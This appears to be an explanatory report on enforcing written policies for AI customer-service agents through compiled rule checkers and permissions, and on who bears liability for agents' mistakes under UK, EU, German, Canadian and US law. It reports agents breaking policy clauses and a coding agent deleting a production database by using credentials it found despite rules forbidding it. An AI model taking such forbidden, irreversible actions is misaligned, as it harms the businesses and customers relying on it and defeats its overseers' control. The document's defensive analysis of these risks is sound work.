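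A filter for such a policy must therefore get some cases wrong, give no answer in some, or run forever. It can still be safe if it blocks too much, for example by refusing to send any program at all. But a vendor who says its filter can enforce any policy a customer writes is promising the impossible.

The theorem doesn't affect the £200 rule, because the checker only compares two numbers and looks for an approval in a finite list, which always ends with an answer. The designers of these rule languages gave up some expressive power to guarantee that checks finish. Cedar has no loops. FORGE uses Datalog, an old language for querying databases, in which every check on a finite set of facts finishes and gives exactly one result. The goodwill rule fails because nobody has said precisely what "reasonable" means, not because of the theorem, and a more powerful language wouldn't help.

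### What the guarantees cover

Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a call forbidden by the compiled rules never runs, as long as every relevant call passes through the checker before it takes effect and the checker receives accurate facts. They don't guarantee the translation from prose, which they treat as a separate job for whoever writes the policy.

Amazon offers something similar in Policy in AgentCore, which became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). All the agent's requests to its tools go through a gateway, which blocks any request that no rule permits and hides tools the agent could never use. The guarantee covers only traffic that goes through the gateway. AgentCore is a product for developers, so the retailer would get these checks only if its vendor or integrator had built on it.

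Yu and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of how much compiled rules reduce breaches. They ran a small open model on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, first with the written policy in the prompt and then with compiled rules added. They counted breaches using separate, handwritten rules, so that the compiled rules weren't used to judge their own performance.

| Share of record-changing calls that broke the policy | Prompt only | With compiled rules |
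|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% |

The starting rates are high partly because Yu and colleagues counted breaches strictly. The policies require the customer's confirmation before any change, and the researchers required a new "yes" for each one. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the starting rates drop to 36.8% and 13.6%. The compiled rules still removed most of these breaches, lowering the rates to 2.6% and 5.3%.

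An agent that did nothing would also have a low violation rate. In the airline tests, the agent made only 116 changes with the compiled rules, compared with 353 without them. But it completed 47.6% of tasks, up from 39.2%, so it had not simply stopped working. That gain, measured on single attempts, could be due to chance, but the gain in completing the same task several times in a row is clearer. In the retail tests, the number of changes and the success rate hardly fell.

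Of the 40 breaches that remained in retail, 21 broke two clauses that the compiler had not translated into rules. One of these clauses restricts where refund money may go, which is important for a shop. Yu and colleagues say that a clause the compiler misses goes "silently unenforced". The software raises no alarm because the checker has no rule for that clause.

FORGE's tests used much stronger models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). With compiled rules, their average success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. FORGE blocked at least one call in 199 of 1,968 runs, and the agent still completed the task in 160 of those, usually because it could correct its mistake and try again. The blocked calls included 24 attempts to send a refund to the wrong place. A typical check took less than a thousandth of a second, which is too short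 a delay to justify leaving it out.

These results don't show how many breaches of the original airline and retail policies remained, because Palumbo and colleagues report task success and blocked calls instead. Their compiled airline policy is looser than its source in at least one respect. Under the written policy, the agent must describe a change and get a "yes" before making it. The compiled rule accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even one about a different booking. Even though FORGE enforces the compiled rule exactly, an agent could still make a change that the customer never agreed to.

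Compiled rules can also be too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for an agent that works with medical records into Cedar. Earlier researchers had hand-coded only 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues then tested the new rules on recorded runs of the agent. In 86 runs on ordinary tasks, the agent tried to change a record and the hand-coded rules had found nothing wrong. The new rules blocked 85 of those runs.

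Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy, and they probably do. But a hospital couldn't use an agent whose rules stop nearly every attempt to change a record. The rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a change. The agent may have skipped those steps, or the rules may be too strict to work with. We can't tell which, because the study measured coverage and not whether the agent could still do its job. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers faced with overly narrow rules tend to switch the protection off.

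Yu and colleagues measured this tradeoff in a simulated workplace chat, where the agent could act only on people, channels and links that the user had named. The rule stopped every attack they tried, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Employees often ask for a summary of an article that a colleague has posted, for example, which requires the agent to open a link the user hasn't named. A similar rule should block fewer of the retailer's legitimate refunds, because the customer usually names the order.

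### Who checks the translation

Translation itself is cheap. Yu and colleagues paid $1.02 to have a leading commercial model translate the airline policy. To make the job safer, they had a person first list 34 conditions that the software could test, so the model only had to match sentences in the policy to conditions and tools. They ran the translation five times and kept the rules that a majority of runs produced.

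Many of the translated rules were still defective. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. For example, the shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer, so the agent could never have done anything. When Yu and colleagues switched off all their checks in a separate trial, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work.

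These structural checks detect rules that can't function, but they can miss working rules that misstate the policy. In a trial, a telecoms policy included the instruction "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

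Having an expert write the rules doesn't solve the problem either. The airline's policy says that basic economy flights cannot be modified, but another clause lets those passengers change cabin. The compiled rule blocked cabin changes, and so did the rule that people had written by hand to measure breaches.

So someone has to compare each compiled rule with what the business meant. AWS returns each rule next to the sentence it came from and lists the sentences it could not translate. For the retailer, that list would show which rules still depend on the model following them. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* adds that automated analysis can find rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. But AWS says these checks can't confirm that a rule matches what its author meant, and it leaves that judgement to the document's owner.

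For the retailer, that person can't read code. AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* says that the feature lets non-technical users create rules in plain English, and it advises them to review the output. Elsewhere, AWS says that auditors with no technical background can understand a Cedar rule, but it cites no study of such readers. Cedar looks a lot like English, but its details are harder to understand. AWS presents a rule that permits refunds when the amount is "< 500" and explains that requests over $500 will always fail. A request for exactly $500 also fails, which a reader relying on the explanation would miss.

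A business can check a translation in several ways without reading it. Palumbo and colleagues check coverage, meaning every requirement in the prose has at least one rule, and faithfulness, meaning every rule has a requirement that justifies it. A coverage check should catch a missing clause about refund destinations, but it would miss the confusion of pounds and pence because the £200 limit would still have a rule.

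A model could also paraphrase the compiled rule back into prose so that the author can compare the two versions. Anyone who runs a business would see that "Block payment requests while a bill is overdue" is wrong. The model should not see the original sentence, or it may repeat it. Even then, a fluent paraphrase could easily blur the difference between "more than £200" and "£200 or more".

Models can also write test cases. Yu and colleagues describe a system by Zwerdling and colleagues that generates code for each tool. A model writes examples of compliance and violation, and the system regenerates the code until it passes tests based on them. This catches careless mistakes. But a model that has misunderstood the policy may build the same misunderstanding into the tests, and the code will then pass. The same concern applies to Mondl and colleagues' use of a second model to compare each rule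 with its source.

The most promising method for the retailer is to write the tests itself, because this requires knowing the business but not how to code. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, which covers a related product, describes tests in which the person writing the rules supplies an example and the expected result, so a failure shows where the rules differ from what that person intended. The retailer could test its £200 rule with these invented requests, assuming it wants the limit to apply to each order as a whole.

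| Request | Right result | Mistake that a wrong result would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| £150, no approval | Allow | The tool counts in pence |
| Exactly £200, no approval | Allow | "Above £200" became "£200 or more" |
| £260, no approval | Block | The rule is missing or switched off |
| £260, manager approved this refund | Allow | The checker does not receive approvals |
| £260, manager approved a different order | Block | Approvals are not tied to an order |
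| £260, manager approved £210 on this order | Block | Approvals are not tied to an amount |
| £150 twice on one order, one after the other | Allow, then block | There is no running total |
| £150 twice on one order, at the same moment | Allow only one | The total leaves out unfinished refunds |
| £150 twice on one order, in separate chats | Allow, then block | The total covers only one chat |

The vendor or integrator would have to run the tests, but anyone at the retailer could write them and understand the results. The retailer should ask for a new run whenever somebody changes the rule or the refund tool, since a rule written for pounds would be wrong if an update switched the tool to pence. AWS also lets a developer run new rules in a mode that records what they would have blocked without blocking anything. After a week in this mode, the retailer could check the record for refunds that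 should have been allowed. It would still need the tests to find refunds that the rule wrongly allowed.

### Rules and permissions

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software company. Written safety rules forbade the deletion, but the agent had found credentials that allowed it.

An agent has permission to do whatever other systems will accept from it, even if a written rule forbids it. The retailer's refund tool accepts any amount, so the agent has permission to refund any amount, regardless of the policy. A compiled rule makes this permission conditional, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the payment system. If the agent finds a password or access key that lets it contact that system directly, its request will bypass the checker. Neither FORGE's guarantee nor AWS's covers that case.

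Permissions are cruder than compiled rules. Palumbo and colleagues object that broad restrictions, such as a ban on all external email, prevent legitimate work along with the attacks. A simple ceiling on refunds can't make an exception for a refund that a manager has approved. But simple permissions need no translation, and a firm without engineers can set many of them in the ordinary settings of its shop and payment systems, or ask its integrator to do so:

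- Disconnect tools that the agent doesn't need, such as those that create discount codes or delete records.
- Give the agent its own login with the most limited staff role that lets it do its work, and never the owner's login.
- Set a £200 ceiling on the agent's refunds in the payment system, and have a manager make larger ones by hand.
- Set a daily limit on its total refunds, or pay them from an account that holds only a small balance.
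- Let it read delivery dates and approvals but not change them.
- Keep passwords and access keys out of any document or folder that it can search, and cancel old ones.
- Keep backups under a login that the agent does not have.

Not every system offers all of these settings. The retailer can check the ceiling by asking the integrator to attempt a £201 refund from the agent's login and show that the payment system refuses it.

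Limits like these cap the loss even when the agent's behaviour is unpredictable. With only the £200 ceiling, one wrongful refund in each of the day's roughly 137 conversations could cost the retailer up to £27,400. With a daily limit of £1,000, it could lose no more than £1,000 a day to wrongful refunds. (All of these figures are assumptions.) If the agent uses up the limit by noon, customers with valid claims will have to wait for a member of staff.

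## Who must compensate the person harmed

Limits on refunds protect the retailer's money, but they don't help a customer who loses money because of the agent. The agent might refuse a refund that the terms allow, or give a customer false information that they then rely on. More rarely, its advice could contribute to an injury, for example if it says a cracked kettle is safe to use.

Whether the customer gets compensation, and from whom, depends on the type of legal claim they bring, because each type requires different proof and can be brought against different businesses. The law also differs between countries, so this section treats the retailer as trading in England. Most legal decisions about chatbots come from Canada, Germany and the United States, so an English judge could use their reasoning but would not have to follow it.

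### Broken terms and false statements

A customer who is wrongly refused a refund has the easiest claim. If the retailer's terms promise a refund within 30 days of delivery and the customer asks on day 20, refusing is a breach of contract. The customer has to prove the terms, the dates and the price, but not that anyone was careless. It is therefore no defence that the retailer's written policy stated the 30-day rule correctly and the agent misapplied it. If the goods were faulty, the customer also has rights under consumer law that the retailer's own rules can't remove.

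Claims over false statements require more proof. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small disputes. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested booking at the normal price and applying for the reduced fare afterwards, which the airline did not allow. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* points out that the chatbot's answer also linked to a page with the correct rule. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", according to Business Law Today, but still refused a refund, and Moffatt claimed $880.

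The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, and that Moffatt relied on it and lost money as a result.

Air Canada denied that it was liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The passage quoted in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024) shows that the separate-entity argument was the tribunal's reading of a defence the airline had not explained, though later accounts often present it as the airline's own. The tribunal answered that a chatbot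 is just part of the website and that the airline is responsible for everything there. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that Moffatt won $650.88 in damages. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The decision has had far more attention than its legal weight justifies. In a message to fellow law academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The airline also defended itself poorly. It gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the tribunal never had to decide how much care would have been enough. A retailer that could show it had tested its agent, reviewed transcripts and made corrections would have an argument that Air Canada did not make.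 An instruction to promise nothing beyond the terms would be weak evidence of care on its own, because agents often break such rules.

An English customer might have an easier claim. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a customer who lost money by entering a contract because of the business's false statement of fact does not have to prove negligence. The business has to prove that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to do so. The retailer would struggle to prove that it believed the statement, because nobody at the firm had read it.

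The customer could also argue that the agent's promise became part of the contract. The retailer's private rules are a poor defence, because they don't limit what customers may reasonably think the agent can offer. The timing of the promise matters more, because English law usually enforces a promise only if the customer gave something in exchange. If the agent offers free returns for a year and the customer then buys something, the offer may bind the retailer. But if it promises a £500 refund to someone who bought a sofa last month, the customer will often have given nothing in exchange, although dropping a genuine complaint would count.

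A customer also generally can't enforce an offer they know is a mistake. In 2005 Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to enforce orders for laser printers that a website had priced at S$66 instead of S$3,854, because the buyers knew about the error. The customer who talked a shop's chat assistant into an 80% discount would probably face the same objection.

### Statutes on electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, provides that an "electronic agent" can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed its actions. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without review by an individual, which appears to include AI agents. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person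 whom the contract would bind.

These statutes remove the defence that no human at the business agreed to the deal. The customer would still have to prove what the agent agreed to and that it was acting for the shop. The claim would be against the shop, since the vendor is not a party to the sale. The basic rule applies whether or not the business has a written policy, and even if it knew nothing about the transaction. But ordinary contract law still applies, including the law on mistakes.

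Under the model statute, an individual who makes an error while dealing with an electronic agent can undo the result if the system offered no chance to correct the error and the individual acts promptly. The provision gives a business no similar right when its own system makes the error.

England has no equivalent statute, but its courts have long accepted that a machine can make contracts for its owner. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the Court of Appeal held that a car park could not rely on a condition that its ticket machine brought to the driver's attention too late. A warning about AI errors that appears only after a sale would presumably fail for the same reason.

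A written policy could be more useful under the model law on automated contracting that the UN's trade-law commission adopted in 2024. The model law attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But a customer can't rely on an action that the business could not reasonably have expected if the customer knew or should have known that the business did not expect it. The retailer's written ban on unauthorised discounts would be some evidence of what the retailer expected, though not of what the customer knew. The model law has force only in countries that have enacted it.

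### When the agent's words are the company's own

In May 2026 two German courts treated statements by an AI system as the conduct of the company that offered it. Both cases were about injunctions, which are court orders to stop doing something. German law does not require proof of fault for an injunction, but it usually does for damages.

The better-known ruling came from Munich on 28 May. Google's search engine had answered a query about a publishing house with an AI-written summary, which stated that the firm was known for dubious practices and linked it to companies associated with subscription traps. None of the listed sources made that connection. The court, LG München I (2026), held that the summary was Google's own statement because it used its own words and structure and contained claims that were not in the sources. It added that Google had introduced the AI and that only Google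 could influence its algorithms.

Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court replied that whoever makes a statement is not normally excused just because others can check it. It ordered Google to stop repeating most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. It awarded no damages, and Google announced an appeal, according to Security Management.

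Google built the system that wrote the summary, whereas the retailer can change only a few sentences in somebody else's software. On 12 May, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm ruled in a case closer to the retailer's position. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a beauty clinic whose chatbot falsely told a visitor that its two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot also gave them two specialist titles that do not exist.

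The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside company had built and trained it, and that the training had used only accurate material from the clinic. It also argued that people know AI makes mistakes. The court rejected all of these defences. The clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and could set limits on its answers, so the answers were the clinic's own commercial conduct. As proof of this control, the court noted that after the complaint the clinic had the prompt changed so that the chatbot would answer questions about specialists neutrally, and added a filter that suppressed the German word for a medical specialist.

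On this reasoning, a written policy helps the claimant. The retailer's four rules would show that it could instruct its agent and did so, which makes it easier to treat the agent's answers as the retailer's own. But a prompt seems to provide less control than this reasoning implies. The clinic also had a filter, ordinary code that ran after the model had answered, so it had more control than a firm that can only edit written instructions. The judgment does not separate the filter's effect from that of the new instruction.

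The repair did not end the case either. The clinic would not sign a promise to pay a penalty for any repeat, so the court found that the risk of repetition remained. It granted the injunction and ordered the clinic to pay €260 towards the association's costs. The court did not decide whether a business is also liable for false statements that a user provokes with loaded questions, which could matter in a case like the 80% discount.

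A business that lacks control may still be liable in Germany for failing to obtain it. *Trust is not enough*, a commentary on a German Supreme Court decision, discusses a shop that supplied product data from which Google generated advertisements. The commentary explains that the shop could not defend itself by claiming no influence over the advertisements, because it could have secured that influence.

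DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the Hamm ruling with *Moffatt* and suggests that courts may now in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell customers. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, likewise sees German courts converging on the same result under different statutes. Both may well be right about where the law is heading, but it is not settled. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that a Frankfurt court accepted in 2025 that Google could be liable for AI summaries, but dismissed the case because the summary was not false.

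### Negligence and the autonomy defence

Negligence matters most when someone has suffered physical harm or has no contract with the business. Suppose the retailer's agent tells a customer that a cracked kettle is safe, and the kettle scalds a guest. The guest would have to prove that the retailer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the injury. Negligence is much less useful for a refused refund, because English courts usually don't award negligence damages for purely financial loss unless the defendant took responsibility for the person's financial interests, for example by giving advice.

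A written policy can help or harm the retailer's defence. A rule such as "Never tell a customer that damaged electrical goods are safe" shows that the retailer thought about the danger, but it also proves that the danger was foreseeable. The court would ask whether writing the rule was a reasonable precaution. The retailer could hardly claim to be surprised that the agent broke the rule if its vendor warns, as Intercom does, that the agent can skip a correctly configured rule. If the platform could, at little cost, have passed every message about damaged electrical goods to a member of staff, the rule alone would look inadequate.

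A business can take reasonable care and still have its agent make a mistake. A shop that tested the agent with obvious safety questions, read a sample of transcripts and fixed the faults it found might have done enough. The Hamm court held in the alternative that the clinic would have been responsible even under a duty-of-care test, because visitors to a beauty clinic were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications. The clinic could easily have prevented the false answers before launch. A business should find it easier to defend a wrong answer to a strange question that nobody would think to test.

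California's AB 316, enacted in 2025 and in force since January 2026, bars a defence in cases where a claimant alleges harm from an AI system. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system can't argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This wording covers deployers, vendors and model developers. DLA Piper points out that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or the comparative fault of others.

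AB 316 bars a defense but doesn't create a new right to compensation. If the kettle accident happened in California, the shop could not argue in its defense that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that the vendor had changed the model overnight or that nobody could have foreseen the answer. Courts may find it hard to separate the forbidden argument about autonomy from the permitted one about foreseeability, because how unpredictable a model's answers are is relevant to both.

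A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped claimants prove negligence-type claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. These claims remain mostly a matter for each country's law.

### When the vendor acts for its customer

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test case on a vendor's liability to people it has no contract with. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, sued the company in California in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday was not the employer, so the court had to decide whether discrimination law applied to it.

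The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was its customers' "agent" in the legal sense, meaning a person or business that acts on another's behalf. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that this argument was plausible because the customers had allegedly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025 the court also let the age claims proceed provisionally as a group. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the court rejected Workday's objection that the effects of its tools could differ from one employer to another.

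The case is still far from a finding of liability. On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law and a federal disability claim to go ahead. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) also reports that Workday says the allegations are false and that its tools don't make hiring decisions. In July the court refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

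*Mobley* would do little to help a customer who has been refused a refund by a retailer's AI agent. The federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, which lets claimants bring claims directly against the vendor. Sales law has no similar rule. A legal agent who makes a contract for a named business does not usually become a party to it, so the vendor would not normally owe the refund even if it counted as the retailer's legal agent.

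The reasoning would matter more if the retailer used an AI agent to screen applicants for its warehouse. A rejected applicant would have to show that the retailer had delegated part of the hiring decision to the vendor's software, and that the screening was discriminatory. An instruction to "reject unsuitable candidates" leaves nearly all of the judgement to the vendor's system. A detailed prose policy might help the vendor argue that it only applied the retailer's criteria, but putting a rule against discrimination in the prompt would not show that the system had followed it.

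### Product liability

Under product liability law, the vendor or the model developer can be liable without proof that either was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It doesn't apply in Great Britain, so for the retailer it would matter mainly in claims by customers in the EU.

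The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused damage. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some circumstances, such as when a manufacturer fails to comply with the order. Only individuals can claim, and only for these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health;
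- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for professional purposes.

A wrongly refused refund almost certainly falls outside this list. The customer has lost £260, but the agent has not injured anyone, damaged property or destroyed data. Under the directive's preamble, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. Financial losses count only when they result from damage on the list, such as wages lost because of a burn. The customer would instead have to rely on contract or consumer law, which the directive leaves in place.

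If the agent's advice about the kettle caused a kitchen fire, the damage would be of the right kind, but the claimant might still have trouble proving a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. The revised directive's preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. A claimant could reply that the software was defective because it produced the dangerous advice itself, whereas a printer only reproduces an author's mistake. Courts have yet to settle the point under the revised directive.

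In such a claim, the vendor would owe the injured customer full compensation even if bad wording in the retailer's written policy contributed to the fire along with a software defect. The retailer may also be liable, because the directive can treat a business that puts its name on a product as the manufacturer. That rule might apply to a shop that presents a rented agent under its own brand, although it is unclear how well it fits a customer-service agent.

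### Who should bear the loss

For everyday losses, such as refused refunds and broken promises, these routes mostly make the deployer liable. One reason to keep the deployer liable is that it chose to use the agent and profits from it. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable for inaccuracies in the work of human writers it hires, and Schneier argues that excusing the same errors by AI would reward companies for replacing their staff.

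Whether the deployer is liable also affects how much it uses the agent. Suppose the agent's mistakes cost the retailer's customers £2,000 a year. Spread over 50,000 conversations, that is 4p each, so a conversation costs 52p in total, of which the retailer pays the vendor 48p. If the retailer never has to pay the other 4p, it has too little reason to hand difficult complaints to its staff.

The case for making the vendor pay relies on an idea from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued for placing losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost. Only the vendor can inspect and improve the harness, and one repair can protect all its customers.

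Suppose a vendor rents the same agent to 500 shops. A fault in how the platform selects rules leads it to refuse valid refunds, which costs each shop's customers £2,000 a year, or £1 million in total. The vendor could spend £150,000 a year on a check that prevents 90% of these losses. Alternatively, each shop could spend £3,000 a year on reading transcripts and prevent half of its own. (All of these figures are assumptions.)

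| Who must pay the customers | What that party does | Cost of prevention | Losses that remain | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each shop | Nothing, since £3,000 would save only £1,000 | £0 | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| The vendor | Adds the check, since £150,000 would save £900,000 | £150,000 | £100,000 | £250,000 |

Customers get their money back in both cases, but making the vendor liable avoids £750,000 of waste. The vendor would probably pass its £250,000 cost on to the shops through higher prices, but each shop would then pay £500 a year instead of £2,000.

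The economist Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that if bargaining took no time or money, the parties could reach the efficient result whoever the law made bear the loss. Each shop could pay the vendor £300 to add the check. But the shops don't know about the fault or about each other, and each would prefer that the others paid, so a shop with 40 staff has little chance of organising such a deal.

The same argument can support making the retailer pay, because who can prevent a loss most cheaply depends on its cause. If the retailer extends its returns period to 60 days on its website but forgets to tell the agent, it could prevent every wrong refusal with a ten-minute edit, while the vendor would have to compare the websites of 500 shops with their agents' instructions. For other faults, the integrator or the model developer may be able to prevent the loss most cheaply.

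This is a good reason to share losses according to cause. Fixed shares are simpler but can weaken incentives. If the vendor had to bear only a third of the losses in the example, the check would save it £300,000 a year. It would still pay £150,000 for the check but would refuse to pay £400,000, even though the check would prevent £900,000 of losses. Sharing by cause avoids this problem, but somebody has to find out what caused each loss. That depends on the agent's records and could easily cost more than a £260 refund.

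Putting the whole loss on the deployer could also put the blame on whoever has the least control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects a technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. The retailer could be in this position if it has to pay for faults in a harness it can't inspect. A manager at the retailer could be too, if they approve refunds using whatever summary the agent provides.

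The comparison only partly fits the retailer. The retailer can decide which tasks to give the agent, set a refund ceiling in its payment system and send certain complaints to staff. It has much less control over whether the model follows a particular written instruction. The Hamm court infers control from a successful correction, so its approach could make a deployer responsible for both its own poor choices about these limits and the model's failure to follow instructions, without distinguishing between them.

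Customers need somebody they can easily sue. They know the shop's name and have its receipt, but they may never learn which vendor or model ran its chatbot. Moffatt could pursue $880 because Air Canada was the one obvious defendant. Few people would bring the same claim if they first had to work out how an airline, a software vendor and a model developer had divided the work. The law can make one business pay the whole sum and then let it recover from the others. The EU's Product Liability Directive does this when several businesses are liable for the same damage.

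This seems the best arrangement for customers, but it gives the vendor a reason to fix faults only if the deployer can recover the money, which depends largely on their contract. If the contract rules out recovery, the retailer pays its £2,000 a year, the vendor loses nothing directly, and the result is the same as in the first row of the table. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for legal changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

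Even with a generous contract, the retailer might not think a single £260 loss worth pursuing, because an expert's report on what went wrong would cost more than the loss itself. It would have a better chance if it combined a year of refunds that failed for the same reason, or joined other shops with the same fault. To do either, it would first have to discover that the losses had a common cause.

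## What regulators require of the business that deploys an agent

A regulator can question the retailer before any customer sues. It can ask how the retailer tested its agent, who checks the agent's work and what the retailer did about the last mistake, and its questions can cover all 50,000 conversations. A firm with only a prose policy can still do the reading, testing and correcting that make up much of what regulators ask for, but it has more trouble proving that this work had any effect.

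### UK consumer law

The most practical official advice for a shop with a refund agent comes from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces UK consumer law. Under its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, a business is responsible for what its agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that buys an agent should also check that the supplier has taken steps to make it follow consumer law. A contract that passes the risk to the supplier doesn't change the shop's position with the regulator, as SCL's *When AI Acts* points out.

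The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, according to the law firm RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). The binding rules are in consumer statutes, which apply whether a person or an AI agent answers the customer. The guidance gives businesses a fairly good idea of what the CMA would look for.

The retailer's rule "Refund only within 30 days of delivery" reasonably describes a shop's voluntary returns offer, but applying it to every request would put the retailer in breach of the law, even if the agent made no mistake. Someone who buys goods online in the UK can usually cancel for any reason until 14 days after delivery, and then has another 14 days to send them back. The shop has up to 14 days after that to pay, so a lawful refund can fall due on day 42. If a faulty kettle fails again after a repair, the customer may be entitled to reject it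 on day 90. In its refund example, the CMA tells businesses to take both sets of rights into account.

A compiled rule would make this worse because it would block every one of those refunds. To find the problem, the retailer needs somebody who knows consumer law rather than an engineer, and a firm of 40 people may not employ anyone with that knowledge. The CMA directs such firms to Business Companion, a website with impartial legal guidance.

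The CMA calls testing a crucial part of preparing an agent and expects businesses to use the results before launch. The retailer can test its agent by typing invented requests into the platform's preview and recording the answers. The CMA does not specify how many tests to run. If the retailer ran 300 realistic test conversations and found no breach, it could be fairly confident that the breach rate was below 1%, because an agent with a 1% rate would get through 300 conversations without a breach only about 5% of the time. At an assumed five minutes per conversation, the tests would take 25 hours.

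A dated spreadsheet of the results would be decent evidence that the retailer had tested its agent. It would be little evidence of how the agent handles requests that nobody thought to test, and it could be out of date within a week if the vendor switched models. The retailer therefore needs the vendor to announce such changes, or it won't know when to test again.

The CMA wants "a human in the loop". In its refund example, it asks only that someone with appropriate experience regularly review exchanges with customers, to check that decisions reflect the nature of each request and any differences in time limits or amounts. Read literally, the phrase could also require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, but that would remove most of the point of having an agent. For small refunds, regular checks afterwards are probably enough.

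The retailer could do this faster by reading the conversations in which the agent refused a refund than by reading a random sample, because most of the conversations are about deliveries. Assuming 1,500 refusals a year, one person could read them all in 125 hours, or about two and a half hours a week. They would be hard to find, because an approved refund is recorded as a tool call, whereas a refusal may appear only as a message in the chat. The mistakes most likely to breach consumer law can therefore be the least visible in the records. The retailer would need the vendor to tag refusals, or an integrator to add a tool that the agent must call when it turns a request down. Even then, the agent might fail to call the tool, and the list would leave out customers whom the agent had discouraged from asking.

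**Correction.** When an agent goes wrong, the CMA expects the business to act quickly, "for example by refining prompts or workflows". Speed matters because a fault affecting one conversation in 20 (an assumed rate) would reach about 200 of the retailer's customers in a month. The retailer can edit a prompt in minutes, and if its platform keeps old versions of the rules, the retailer can show when it made the edit.

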